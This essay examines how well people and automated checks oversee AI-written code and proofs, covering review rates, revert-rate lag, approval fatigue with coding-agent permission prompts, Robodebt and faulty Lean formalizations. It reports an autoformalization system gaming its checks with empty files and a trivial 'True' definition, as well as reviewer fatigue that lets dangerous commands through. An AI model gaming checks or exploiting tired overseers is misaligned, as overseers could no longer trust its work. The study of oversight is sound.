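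These are opinions and memories, and only 9% of the people invited responded. Some results were positive, though. Descriptions have improved, probably because AI writes them, and reviewers saw authors repeat the same mistakes less often. Most respondents also thought AI had made their own reviews better and faster, but those who used AI for reviewing found it no easier to keep up than those who didn't.

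One interviewee described an AI tool's fix that solved the reported problem but would have broken the way nearly everyone viewed their email. The team noticed only after merging it. A reviewer who checked only whether the fix solved the reported problem would have approved it.

Open-source projects show a different trend. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in mid-2025 more than half of the merged pull requests written by agents had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for code written by people. The paper also cites research in which 40.1% of agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with a corresponding share of 21.5% for human pull requests.

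Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less if not. The developer is a fairly good check on execution errors, because they are reading code they didn't write, but a poor check on input errors, because they are judging the result of their own mistaken request.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI, and this share held steady. The share was typically about 8 points lower for pull requests with signs of AI, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

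The review rate was much lower, below 30%, for a heavily automated group that the paper calls "fleet operators". But these contributors already got less review than others in early 2024, before agents were in use, when their rate was about 50%.

### Why a low revert rate can be misleading

A team can only revert an error that somebody has found, so if errors take longer to find, the revert rate can fall for a while even as the code gets worse.

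A hypothetical team merges 1,000 changes a month. Of these, 2% are faulty, and the team finds and reverts each faulty change a month later. In month 1, it starts using AI and merges 2,000 changes a month. In this scenario, 3% are now faulty, and each takes four months to find because hurried reviewers miss more of them.

| Month | Changes merged | Reverts | Reverts as a share of changes | Faulty changes not yet found |
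|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 20 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 20 | 1% | 60 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 0 | 0% | 120 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 0 | 0% | 180 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 0 | 0% | 240 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 60 | 3% | 240 |

For four months the team's figures look better than ever, while the number of hidden faults grows twelvefold. These faults are another form of Cooper's undiscovered rework. The revert rate matches the true share of faulty changes only from month 5, and it never measures how many are still hidden.

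Growth in output has a similar effect even if the lag stays the same. At He's company, the number of pull requests grew by roughly 9% a month. If faults took three months to surface, each month's reverts would come from an earlier, smaller batch of changes, and the revert share would be more than a fifth too low. Developers probably revert most faults within days, in which case this makes little difference. The larger problem is that the share of AI-written changes rose fastest after November 2025 and the data end in April 2026, so many of those changes had less than six months to fail.

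Other favourable results have the same weakness. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that developers reverted changes by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 32% less often than changes by people. When a person fixed a bug, Claude Code had made the previous change to that file a third as often as its share of the project's work would predict.

That second measure leaves out bugs that agents fixed themselves, which could matter because 55.4% of Claude Code's changes contain words associated with bug fixes. Newer code has also had less time for anyone to find its bugs, and developers may give agents safer tasks.

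*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traces bug fixes back to the changes that introduced the bugs, and also finds that agents introduced slightly fewer bugs than humans. But *Will It Survive?* (2026) cites a study in which developers reverted the work of Devin, a highly autonomous agent, more often than human work.

These results are evidence against the fear that AI-written code fails so obviously that teams have to revert it at once, because those reverts would already have shown up. They are much weaker evidence about faults that take months to appear.

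Some companies are preparing to deal with more errors after release. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify responded to the extra changes by revising its testing, its monitoring and its ability to roll back (return to an earlier version). Rolling back quickly limits the harm from a fault only if somebody notices it.

### How long do the defects last?

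Following individual defects over time avoids part of this problem. Liu and colleagues did this for 302,600 sets of changes that AI tools made in 6,299 open-source projects. They used programs to scan the code for known kinds of problems before and after each set of changes, which showed the problems it had introduced. They then checked whether those problems were still in the latest version.

About 23% of the problems were still there. The share hardly depended on age:

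| Time since the AI tool introduced the problem | Problems tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| More than 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

The flat pattern suggests that when developers remove a problem, they usually do so within three months, and that problems that last longer tend to stay. If developers removed problems at a steady rate, far fewer of the old ones would be left. This reading is likely but not certain, because the groups come from different projects and tool versions.

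The 23% also isn't a count of undiscovered errors. Almost nine in ten of all the problems were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain without breaking it. Developers may know about these and not care. Problems that disappeared weren't necessarily found either, because someone may have deleted the file for another reason. The researchers did not track human-written code in the same way, so the study can't show whether AI's problems last longer than people's.

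Their individual cases give a better idea of detection lag. A developer fixed one careless piece of error handling within hours, and another removed an unused variable the next day. In Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting web pages, Devin wrote code that used a variable it had never defined, so the program would crash whenever it reached that line. The error was fixed after 42 days. In December 2024, an agent added code that can wait forever for a reply from another computer, and that code was still in place when the researchers looked in 2026.

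A scanning program can flag the Firecrawl error in moments, so the 42 days came from waiting for someone to run the check or act on its result. At He's company, a developer would have submitted about 30 pull requests over a 42-day period before the surge and about 62 after it. Few of them would rely on any one error, but if that fraction stayed the same, the amount of work exposed to the error would roughly double.

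Other researchers have measured how long lines of code last before anyone changes them, with conflicting results. One study found that lines written by people last longer than lines written by agents. Xia and Miller followed 182 projects for a year and found no clear difference overall, but they did find that agents' lines were about 49% more likely at any given moment to receive a fix for a defect.

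Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested how much such results depend on the method by analysing 854,139 lines from 215 projects in 88 ways. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, lasted about as long as human code or longer in almost every analysis. Devin's code seemed to need changing sooner in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects when they treated every line as independent. When they allowed for lines in the same project changing together, that number fell to 3, which is no more than chance would produce.

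They also found that Xia and Miller's result on defect fixes depends on how a researcher identifies fixes. Simple keyword rules matched human judgement poorly, while language models matched it about as well as two people's judgements match each other.

Even a perfect measure of how long code survives would not show how error detection has changed. A line may last because it is correct or because nobody has checked it, and a higher rate of fixes may mean more faults or faster discovery. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know when each fault entered the code and when someone first noticed it, for faults of similar severity before and after a team adopted AI.

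### When the request is wrong

Suppose a shop manager asks for free delivery on orders over €15 when the company's policy is €50, and an agent builds this. Tests based on the request pass, and a reviewer who compares the code with the request approves it. Nothing breaks, so nobody reverts the change, and a scanning program finds no problem. The line may stay in the code for years, and the shop loses money on every order between €15 and €50 until someone looks at the accounts.

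This change would count as a success by every measure in the previous sections. He and colleagues had no access to the company's issue tracker, where teams keep their requests, so they couldn't compare any change with what someone had asked for. The evidence of steady quality is therefore mostly about execution errors.

Reviewers' accounts suggest that problems with requests now matter more. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards larger questions such as design and intent, partly because AI now catches many small mistakes. That shift should help catch input errors. But more respondents agreed than disagreed that authors now discuss a design with them less before submitting it. Interviewees attributed this to how easy it is to have an agent build a trial version, and one described combining the design and the code in a single pull request.

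As in METR's game, any objection to the idea then comes after the agent has finished the code. If the change works, a busy reviewer may concentrate on that and not question the idea at all.

Vague requests cause a different problem, because the agent has to fill the gaps. One interviewee said that AI tools tend to add things nobody needs, and often asked authors whether they had meant to include them. They often said no. The reviewer found these errors only by asking, because the code alone didn't show what the author had intended. That check fails if the author hasn't read the code and assumes that the agent had a good reason.

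Farrag (2026), in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, reviews 67 sources and argues that weak specifications, rather than weak models, limit the reliability of AI-assisted software. Farrag reasons that because the same request can produce programs that behave differently, a gap in the specification can cause a new fault whenever an agent rewrites the code. If so, developers should correct the request as well as the code, or the next version may lose the correction. The claim that specifications are the main limit has weaker support, because many of the sources predate current agents and Farrag's own trial covered three teams for four months.

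None of these field studies recorded how often coding agents ask a question before they start building. Asking would help most with vague requests. If the manager had written "free delivery on large orders", an agent could notice that the amount was missing, but it has much less reason to question a clear figure like €15.

Faster coding also makes teams less inclined to ask questions. If an agent can build a feature in 20 minutes but the manager takes three hours to answer a question about it, the team will be tempted to let the agent guess. A guess does little harm if the agent states it at the top of the pull request, where the manager can correct it before anyone merges the code. A wrong guess that stays buried in the code introduces an error into everything the team builds on it.

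Some tools try to settle these questions before any coding starts. Spec Kit, which GitHub released in September 2025, has developers write down what they want, checks the text for consistency and divides the work into tasks. This check could catch a specification that gives the limit as €15 in one place and €50 in another, but not one that wrongly gives €15 throughout.

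## Can human reviewers keep pace with automated work?

A reviewer who knows the shop's delivery policy could spot the wrong €15 limit in a minute, but only after getting to that change. How soon they get to it depends on how much other work is waiting.

Suppose changes arrive for review at an average rate of *a* a day, and the reviewer can clear *c* a day. In the simplest model of a queue, changes arrive at random and some take longer to review than others. The average time from arrival to finished review is then:

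average time = 1 / (*c* − *a*)

For a reviewer who can clear 10 changes a day, this gives:

| Changes arriving per day | Average time to finished review | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 99 |

For a reviewer who can check 10 changes a day, going from 5 changes a day to 9 less than doubles the workload but makes the average time from submission to the end of review five times as long. At 5 a day, the reviewer has half the day free and can soon catch up after a busy morning. At 9 a day, only a tenth of the day is free, so the backlog from one busy morning can take days to clear.

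The last column also gives the exposed work if later stages continue without waiting for the review and everything they produce relies on the change. In the first section, speeding up the chain didn't change *d*, the time a result took to reach someone, but here it also makes *d* longer, so an 80% increase in speed exposes nine times as much work.

Once *a* exceeds *c*, the formula no longer applies, because the backlog grows every day. If 20 changes arrive each day, 200 are waiting after four working weeks, and the newest will wait another four weeks. The company can hire more reviewers or hold the work back. Otherwise its reviewers have to skim, or let some changes through unread, as they did at the software company that ordered twice the output.

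Reviewers who skip half of the changes catch half as many errors. If they instead spend half as long on every change, they may catch more or fewer than that. Some slips are as easy to see in five minutes as in ten, but reviewers need time to work out that the request itself was wrong, so skimming probably reduces the detection of input errors most.

### Agents that wait for people

Anthropic's study of its own staff, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that by August 2026 the agents employees directed were working six hours for every hour the employees worked.

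According to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*, the researchers assumed a 40-hour week for each person and added up the running time of every agent, including helpers that agents start for parts of a task. An agent with five helpers can log several hours of running time in one hour, so the ratio of agent hours to human hours doesn't mean the agents did six times as much work as the people.

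According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the agents also spent about 80% of session time waiting for human input. At that rate, a ten-hour session would include two hours of work, and agents ten times as fast would only shorten it to 8.2 hours.

Some of this waiting may not matter, since an agent that has finished its task also waits until somebody gives it another. Hochstein (2026) notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping the agents busy is important to the business. Waiting also has an advantage, because an idle agent isn't building on its mistakes. But this protects the work only if the person checks it before telling the agent to continue.

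Examining all of it is out of the question. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Hochstein takes the figures for single departments from the study:

| Department | Hours needed to read a week's output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
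| Engineering and research | 424 |

An engineer who read for 20 hours a week at 250 words a minute would get through less than 5% of the agents' output, and that speed is too fast for checking code or a contract. However, much of what agents write is probably intermediate work that nobody needs to read.

Employees responded with "meta-work", the study's term for tasks such as building tools that show what the agents are doing. Business Today reports that meta-work's share of interactive sessions rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% the following spring. Such tools address a problem that one of METR's researchers had in the two-day game, when keeping track of other people's agents became a full-time job.

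Some employees had an agent sort requests from other agents. One engineer quoted by Hochstein compared the agents to children who sound equally desperate whether they want a juice box opened or have a bleeding finger.

Reviewing serious changes first would help a lot. Suppose the reviewer who can clear 10 changes a day and receives 9 always drops everything else to deal with a serious one, and one change in ten is serious. The serious changes then take 0.11 days on average instead of a full day, while the others take 1.1 days. But somebody has to recognise the serious ones, and a wrong figure in a specification usually looks like any other figure.

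### Did quality fall at Anthropic?

Diario TI reports that researchers found no difference between code written by agents and code written by humans on several measures of how often people later corrected or deleted the code. The researchers accept that these measures don't cover every aspect of quality.

The measures share the weakness of the revert rates in the previous section, and much of the code was only a few months old when the study came out. According to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, code changes per engineer grew about fivefold between December 2025 and May 2026. Comparing agents' code with human code also hides any problem that affects both. If reviewers have less time for everything, both could get worse together and the comparison would still show no difference.

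Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that the company is unusual. It builds and sells the agents, and it employs people who know them well. The researchers compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who didn't, but staff chose when to adopt them, and engineers with more ambitious projects may have had more reason to start. The evidence that people lack time to review work is convincing for Anthropic, but other companies may reach this limit later or in different places.

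### What people miss when they do look

Reviewers who have enough time can still miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the fault. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which broke one of the written requirements but passed the checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

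The participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5. Reviewers' stated confidence is therefore a poor guide to which work needs a second look.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they found the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference in checking time was probably smaller. Still, at those speeds a reviewer would finish about 44 or 83 tasks in an eight-hour day. If 60 tasks arrive each day, the more careful reviewer falls behind, and a manager who counts finished reviews will prefer the faster one.

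Seeing the agent fail may have made people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task just before had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the defect. The numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

These participants also had a correct brief, an advantage many reviewers lack. All the silent defects were errors the agent made in carrying out the brief, so the experiment didn't test whether people notice a wrong one.

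Psychologists knew about such lapses long before AI agents existed. "Automation bias" is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 flight experiment by Skitka and colleagues, in which participants followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was present. It also cites 1997 work by Parasuraman and Riley on how vigilance fades when people only monitor a system.

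In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed both automation complacency (checking a machine too little) and automation bias (relying too much on its advice) to how people divide their attention. People with several tasks, experts and beginners alike, look less often at one that a machine seems to be handling well. A person supervising several agents is nearly always in that position.

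In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, people said they checked less when little was at stake or when the AI had done well so far. This isn't simply laziness, because if an agent is right 99 times in 100, thoroughly checking every result wastes most of the effort. But the wrong result may look just like the others.

### Approval fatigue

Coding agents can ask a person for permission before each command they run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, and a perfect reviewer would have approved those too, so this figure alone doesn't prove that the users were careless.

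In an experiment, a research firm hired by Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and, partway through, replaced one of the permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests, a decline known as approval fatigue.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers at work may do better. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing the requests in its product with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands and did no worse in long sessions. But even developers three times as careful as the testers would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

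People are more likely to object when they have something substantial to review. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of single requests. A plan sets out what the agent is about to do, so users can notice a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it. The data don't show how many of the rejected plans were wrong, since some users may just have changed their minds.

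### From approving to watching

Experienced users rely less on permission requests. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

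Anthropic infers that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That would be a sensible use of limited attention, since the approvals seem to achieve little.

The figures can also be interpreted less favorably. Users who approve every step can object by refusing the next one, while users who let the agent run have to interrupt it. Part of the rise in interruptions may therefore be the same objections in a different form. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten. And the data can't show whether users who didn't interrupt were watching.

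In 32% of interruptions, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections, which suggests that they often stepped in to fix what they had originally given the agent. When Claude Code stopped on its own, about 35% of the stops were to offer a choice between approaches, and 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The percentages are approximate because Claude sorted the reasons into categories.

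A question from the agent uses a person's attention better than a general instruction to keep watching, because the question points to a particular gap.

Agents also become harder to watch as they work for longer. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, which is short enough for a person to follow. But the longest one in a thousand went from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Watching a turn that long is the kind of monitoring task in which people's vigilance fades.

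### Losing the skill to check

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation: the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose the skills and awareness they need when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), which summarises her point this way, argues that it now applies to AI agents and that "oversight degrades the overseer". A developer who reviews code all day writes less of it, and may slowly get worse at telling good code from bad.

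Their paper is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation or from people's own accounts of losing concentration. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites related research from other professions, on airline pilots whose manual flying skills had suffered from automation and on the risk that doctors who perform colonoscopies lose skill after working with AI.

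In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. The experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but if the pattern holds, practice at directing agents can't replace practice at programming for people who review code.

The supply of skilled reviewers could also shrink. At Anthropic, the junior share of new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, according to Diario TI. Hochstein worries that an industry that stops hiring junior engineers will eventually have no senior ones. In the queue, *c* would then fall over the years while *a* kept rising.

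Mitchell and colleagues add that poor reviews could make the agents harder to review. Companies often use people's approvals to train and evaluate their models. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which are easy to approve but hide more from the reviewer. The paper presents this feedback loop as a possibility and does not measure it.

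Many ways to improve human review have been proposed. Reviewers can write down their own judgement before seeing the agent's answer, so that it influences them less. Employers can have staff regularly do some of the work without AI, or make sure that reviewers don't personally benefit when work passes review. They can also plant known errors and see whether reviewers catch them. Planted errors are especially useful because employers can use them to measure the share of errors that reviewers miss, which can't be worked out from the revert rate.

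Most of these remedies take up time that overloaded reviewers don't have. If the reviewer who receives 9 changes a day also gets a planted error every other day, arrivals rise to 9.5 a day and the average turnaround time doubles from one day to two. A company whose reviewers are nearly at capacity would have to free up reviewer time before adding such tests.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns something for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. People have clearly adapted somewhat, but not always by checking better. Before Anthropic changed the default, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission requests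 switched off.

### When people notice and the work goes on

Someone who finds an error may still be unable to stop the work. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, is an extreme case. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the Department of Human Services designed it to recover supposed overpayments from welfare recipients, going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme relied heavily on "income averaging", and the way it used this method was neither accurate nor lawful.

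Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing and claims benefits for the other half. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so the student appears to have earned A$1,000 in each. The declarations of zero income now look false, and the system calculates a debt, though the student reported everything correctly. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains that the method assumed many people had stable earnings all year, which is unlikely for students and anyone without standard full-time hours.

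The rule was therefore an input error in every calculation that used it.

Before Robodebt, the department also compared tax records with the income people had declared, but it treated a mismatch only as a reason to look further. Compliance officers chose the files with the largest discrepancies and reviewed about 20,000 a year by hand. The new scheme removed most of this human review and used averaged income unless the recipient supplied evidence against it.

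*Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* (Mortgage Business) reports that between July 2015 and November 2019 the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. That is over 90,000 people a year, compared with 20,000 files a year under the old system, many of which may not have led to a debt.

Officials knew about the legal problem from the start. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, reports that the Department of Social Services told Human Services throughout January and February 2015 that the law would need to change. That February the minister signed a document that mentioned this possibility. But the proposal that later went to cabinet didn't disclose how the scheme would use income averaging, and the Commission found it misleading. The warning wasn't passed on with the proposal, so cabinet made the final decision without it.

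APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) says that the public was heavily criticising Robodebt by the end of 2016. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that several oversight agencies held inquiries and that a tribunal repeatedly ruled against income averaging. The government still kept the scheme going until November 2019.

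It probably took so long for several reasons. A tribunal that rules for one person cancels that person's debt but leaves the rule in place for everybody else. The government had introduced the scheme as a budget measure, so stopping it meant giving up expected savings. Those in charge also did not press the question of whether the scheme was legal. In her preface to the report, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Commissioner called it remarkable how little interest there seemed to have been in that question.

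The formula from the first section leaves out this kind of delay. A fuller version is:

exposed work = speed × (detection lag + time to act)

Robodebt's errors were detected almost immediately, but acting on them took more than four years. Nearly three of those years came after public criticism had become intense. If the scheme ran at its average pace, it raised debts against roughly 260,000 people in that time. At the old pace, officers would have reviewed fewer than 60,000 files in the same period.

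Officials had raised the error before the proposal reached cabinet, so finding it sooner would have made no difference. An order to stop issuing debts until somebody had settled the legal question would have helped, but the people who saw the problem had no power to give one.

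## Can automated checks catch a wrong input?

Automated checks avoid several problems that human reviewers have. A test runs within seconds of each change, works as well on the thousandth change as on the first, and can block the work without anyone having to argue for stopping it. For errors the test can detect, both the detection lag and the time to act fall almost to zero.

However, many checks only compare the work with its specification. For example, a test of Robodebt's software could have confirmed that it averaged incomes correctly. This kind of test, called verification, can't show whether the software should have averaged them at all.

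*PHYRD* (2026), a set of research tasks in theoretical physics, provides some evidence of the same divide. When AI models could use computing tools, they made far fewer calculation errors but about as many conceptual errors as they did without the tools. A conceptual error isn't always an input error, because a model can misunderstand a good brief, but either kind can make the answer wrong even when every calculation is right.

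### A proof of the wrong statement

*A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (Tao, 2026) describes a mistranslation in a project on prime numbers. The project's members write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, had translated an inequality containing n^(3/2) into Lean. The translation treated 3 and 2 as whole numbers, and Lean drops the remainder when it divides whole numbers. So 3/2 became 1, and n^(3/2) became n. For n = 100, this gave 100 instead of 1,000.

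AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, quickly proved the inequality as written, and Lean correctly accepted the proof, so verification succeeded. Validation required comparing the Lean statement with the original. Tao took the blame for not doing this carefully enough because the translation had passed Lean's checks and "looked" right. After another contributor pointed out the mistake, Tao approved a corrected statement and asked for a new proof.

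Tao thinks a person writing the proof might have noticed that it was suspiciously easy. Otherwise, the error would have come out when somebody tried to use the result in a later proof, as long as the project's final theorems were stated correctly. A mistake in the final theorems themselves would not come out this way, because no later proof uses them.

### OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts covered 372 families of related results. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

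OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. The company also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying hypotheses. The sign error was an execution error in the first manuscript and an input error in the other two, whose own reasoning may have been sound.

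Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, saw the same thing on a smaller scale when they tested AI agents on physics problems. One agent made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the set.

Accounts differ on who found OpenAI's error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it found the problems in an internal audit. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which draws on Scientific American, reports that the withdrawal came after experts found a significant error. Both could be true if the experts worked for OpenAI, or if an outsider reported the error and the company confirmed it. The difference matters because OpenAI could have run an internal audit before publication, whereas outside experts could find the error only after the manuscripts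 were public.

About half of the results had no computer-checked proof. Infobae, citing OpenAI's repository, reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. The Xena Project, in a November 2026 article, puts the share at about 45% of the papers. According to Fakti, a company representative said about 50% of the results were released without full verification. These figures are based on different counts. OpenAI has promised to add more Lean proofs over time.

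The withdrawn and revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the total, but this is a poor guide to how many contain errors, because few people have read the rest. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of them to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. In Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), another mathematician calls even the roughly 40-page list of summaries overwhelming. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have first announced the manuscripts that had Lean proofs. That would have given other mathematicians safer results to build on while people examined the others.

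OpenAI was more cautious with a later result about Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between particles. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a committee of five physicists kept the 1,147-page proof private because they wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it. Keeping the proof private prevents other people from building on any mistakes in it, but also from finding them.

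### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean checks proofs with a small core program called the kernel, which tests each step against basic rules of logic. It can check proofs that nobody could read. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with prime numbers, written as about 17 million lines of Lean code. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through the checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it.

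The checker can itself contain errors. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a bug in its kernel, the part that checks proofs, which Patrick Hulin had found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). Only a malicious program could exploit that bug. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about sequences of whole numbers, which exploited another bug. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, someone reported this second bug three days after that, and the developers took one hour to fix it. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so they can check a proof with more than one version, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

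noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists further gaps. A file can assume something that it should have proved, or contain "sorry", the word Lean users write in place of a missing proof. Programs can detect both. It is much harder to automate the remaining check, which is whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

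*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates the problem using the standard theorem that every continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum. For example, an unbroken curve over an interval that includes its endpoints has a point at least as high as all the others.

One faulty Lean translation leaves out the condition that the set contains at least one point, which makes the theorem false. Another swaps two phrases, so it reads "for every point, there is a point at least as high". This is true of any curve, because each point is as high as itself. Lean accepts both as properly written statements.

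If a theorem is mistranslated into a false statement, a system that tries to prove it will fail, and somebody may then look at the statement and find the mistake. A mistranslation that makes the theorem trivial can be proved immediately, so the attempt looks like a success. Mistranslations that make a theorem easier to prove are therefore more dangerous, and a faster prover doesn't help to expose them.

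Such mistakes are common when AI does the translating. Of the statements an agent translated in *Beyond Compilation* (2026), 87.2% passed Lean's check, but only 57.7% met the researchers' criterion for faithfulness to the original meaning. About a third of the statements that passed Lean's check therefore failed to meet that criterion. Every system tested had such a gap, though the smallest was only 1.3 percentage points.

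Adding more automatic rules may not close the gap, because a rule that blocks one failure can let a different one through. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a system whose first five translations were all empty files, which passed because an empty file contains no errors. A new rule required at least one substantive declaration, and the system then defined a paper's central concept as "True". After a further correction, it produced the right definition but left out the theorem. Later, it translated a theorem of the form "A if and only if B" in one direction only.

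Even when the formal theorem is right, the written proof that comes with it may not be. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original equals 1. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, ChatGPT corrected the factors and produced a valid proof. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might think the written proof was sound too.

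They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion. In one place, the Lean code proves a weaker estimate than the paper states. In another, it proves a different bound by a different argument. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to put it into Lean and check it.

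Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong, and Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI said its models may have produced two distinct proofs. But a mathematician could use an intermediate result from the paper, believing Lean had checked it. If that result were wrong, it would be an input error in the mathematician's own work.

The three researchers also show that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully. People and models can still check individual theorems.

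Checking a theorem's statement takes a person much less work than checking its proof. Rute (2025) recommends "challenge files", which state the theorem before anyone proves it. People can then check the theorem and its definitions and leave the proof to the kernel. Rute warns that the challenge file can also be wrong, so someone still has to read it carefully.

### How much do AI reviewers catch?

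Unlike the kernel, an AI reviewer can compare the formal statement with the paper, or a result with the question it was meant to answer. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) divides the work between a program, which checks whether a proof is complete, and a language model, which judges whether the Lean statement matches the theorem in the paper.

How well AI reviewers do depends heavily on what material they are given. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested whether a language model could find hidden flaws in research done by other AI systems. The model reviewed either the finished paper alone or the paper together with the code and the logs of what the systems had done.

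| Flaw | Flawed work flagged, paper alone | Sound work flagged, paper alone | Flawed work flagged, with logs and code | Sound work flagged, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an unsuitable benchmark | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
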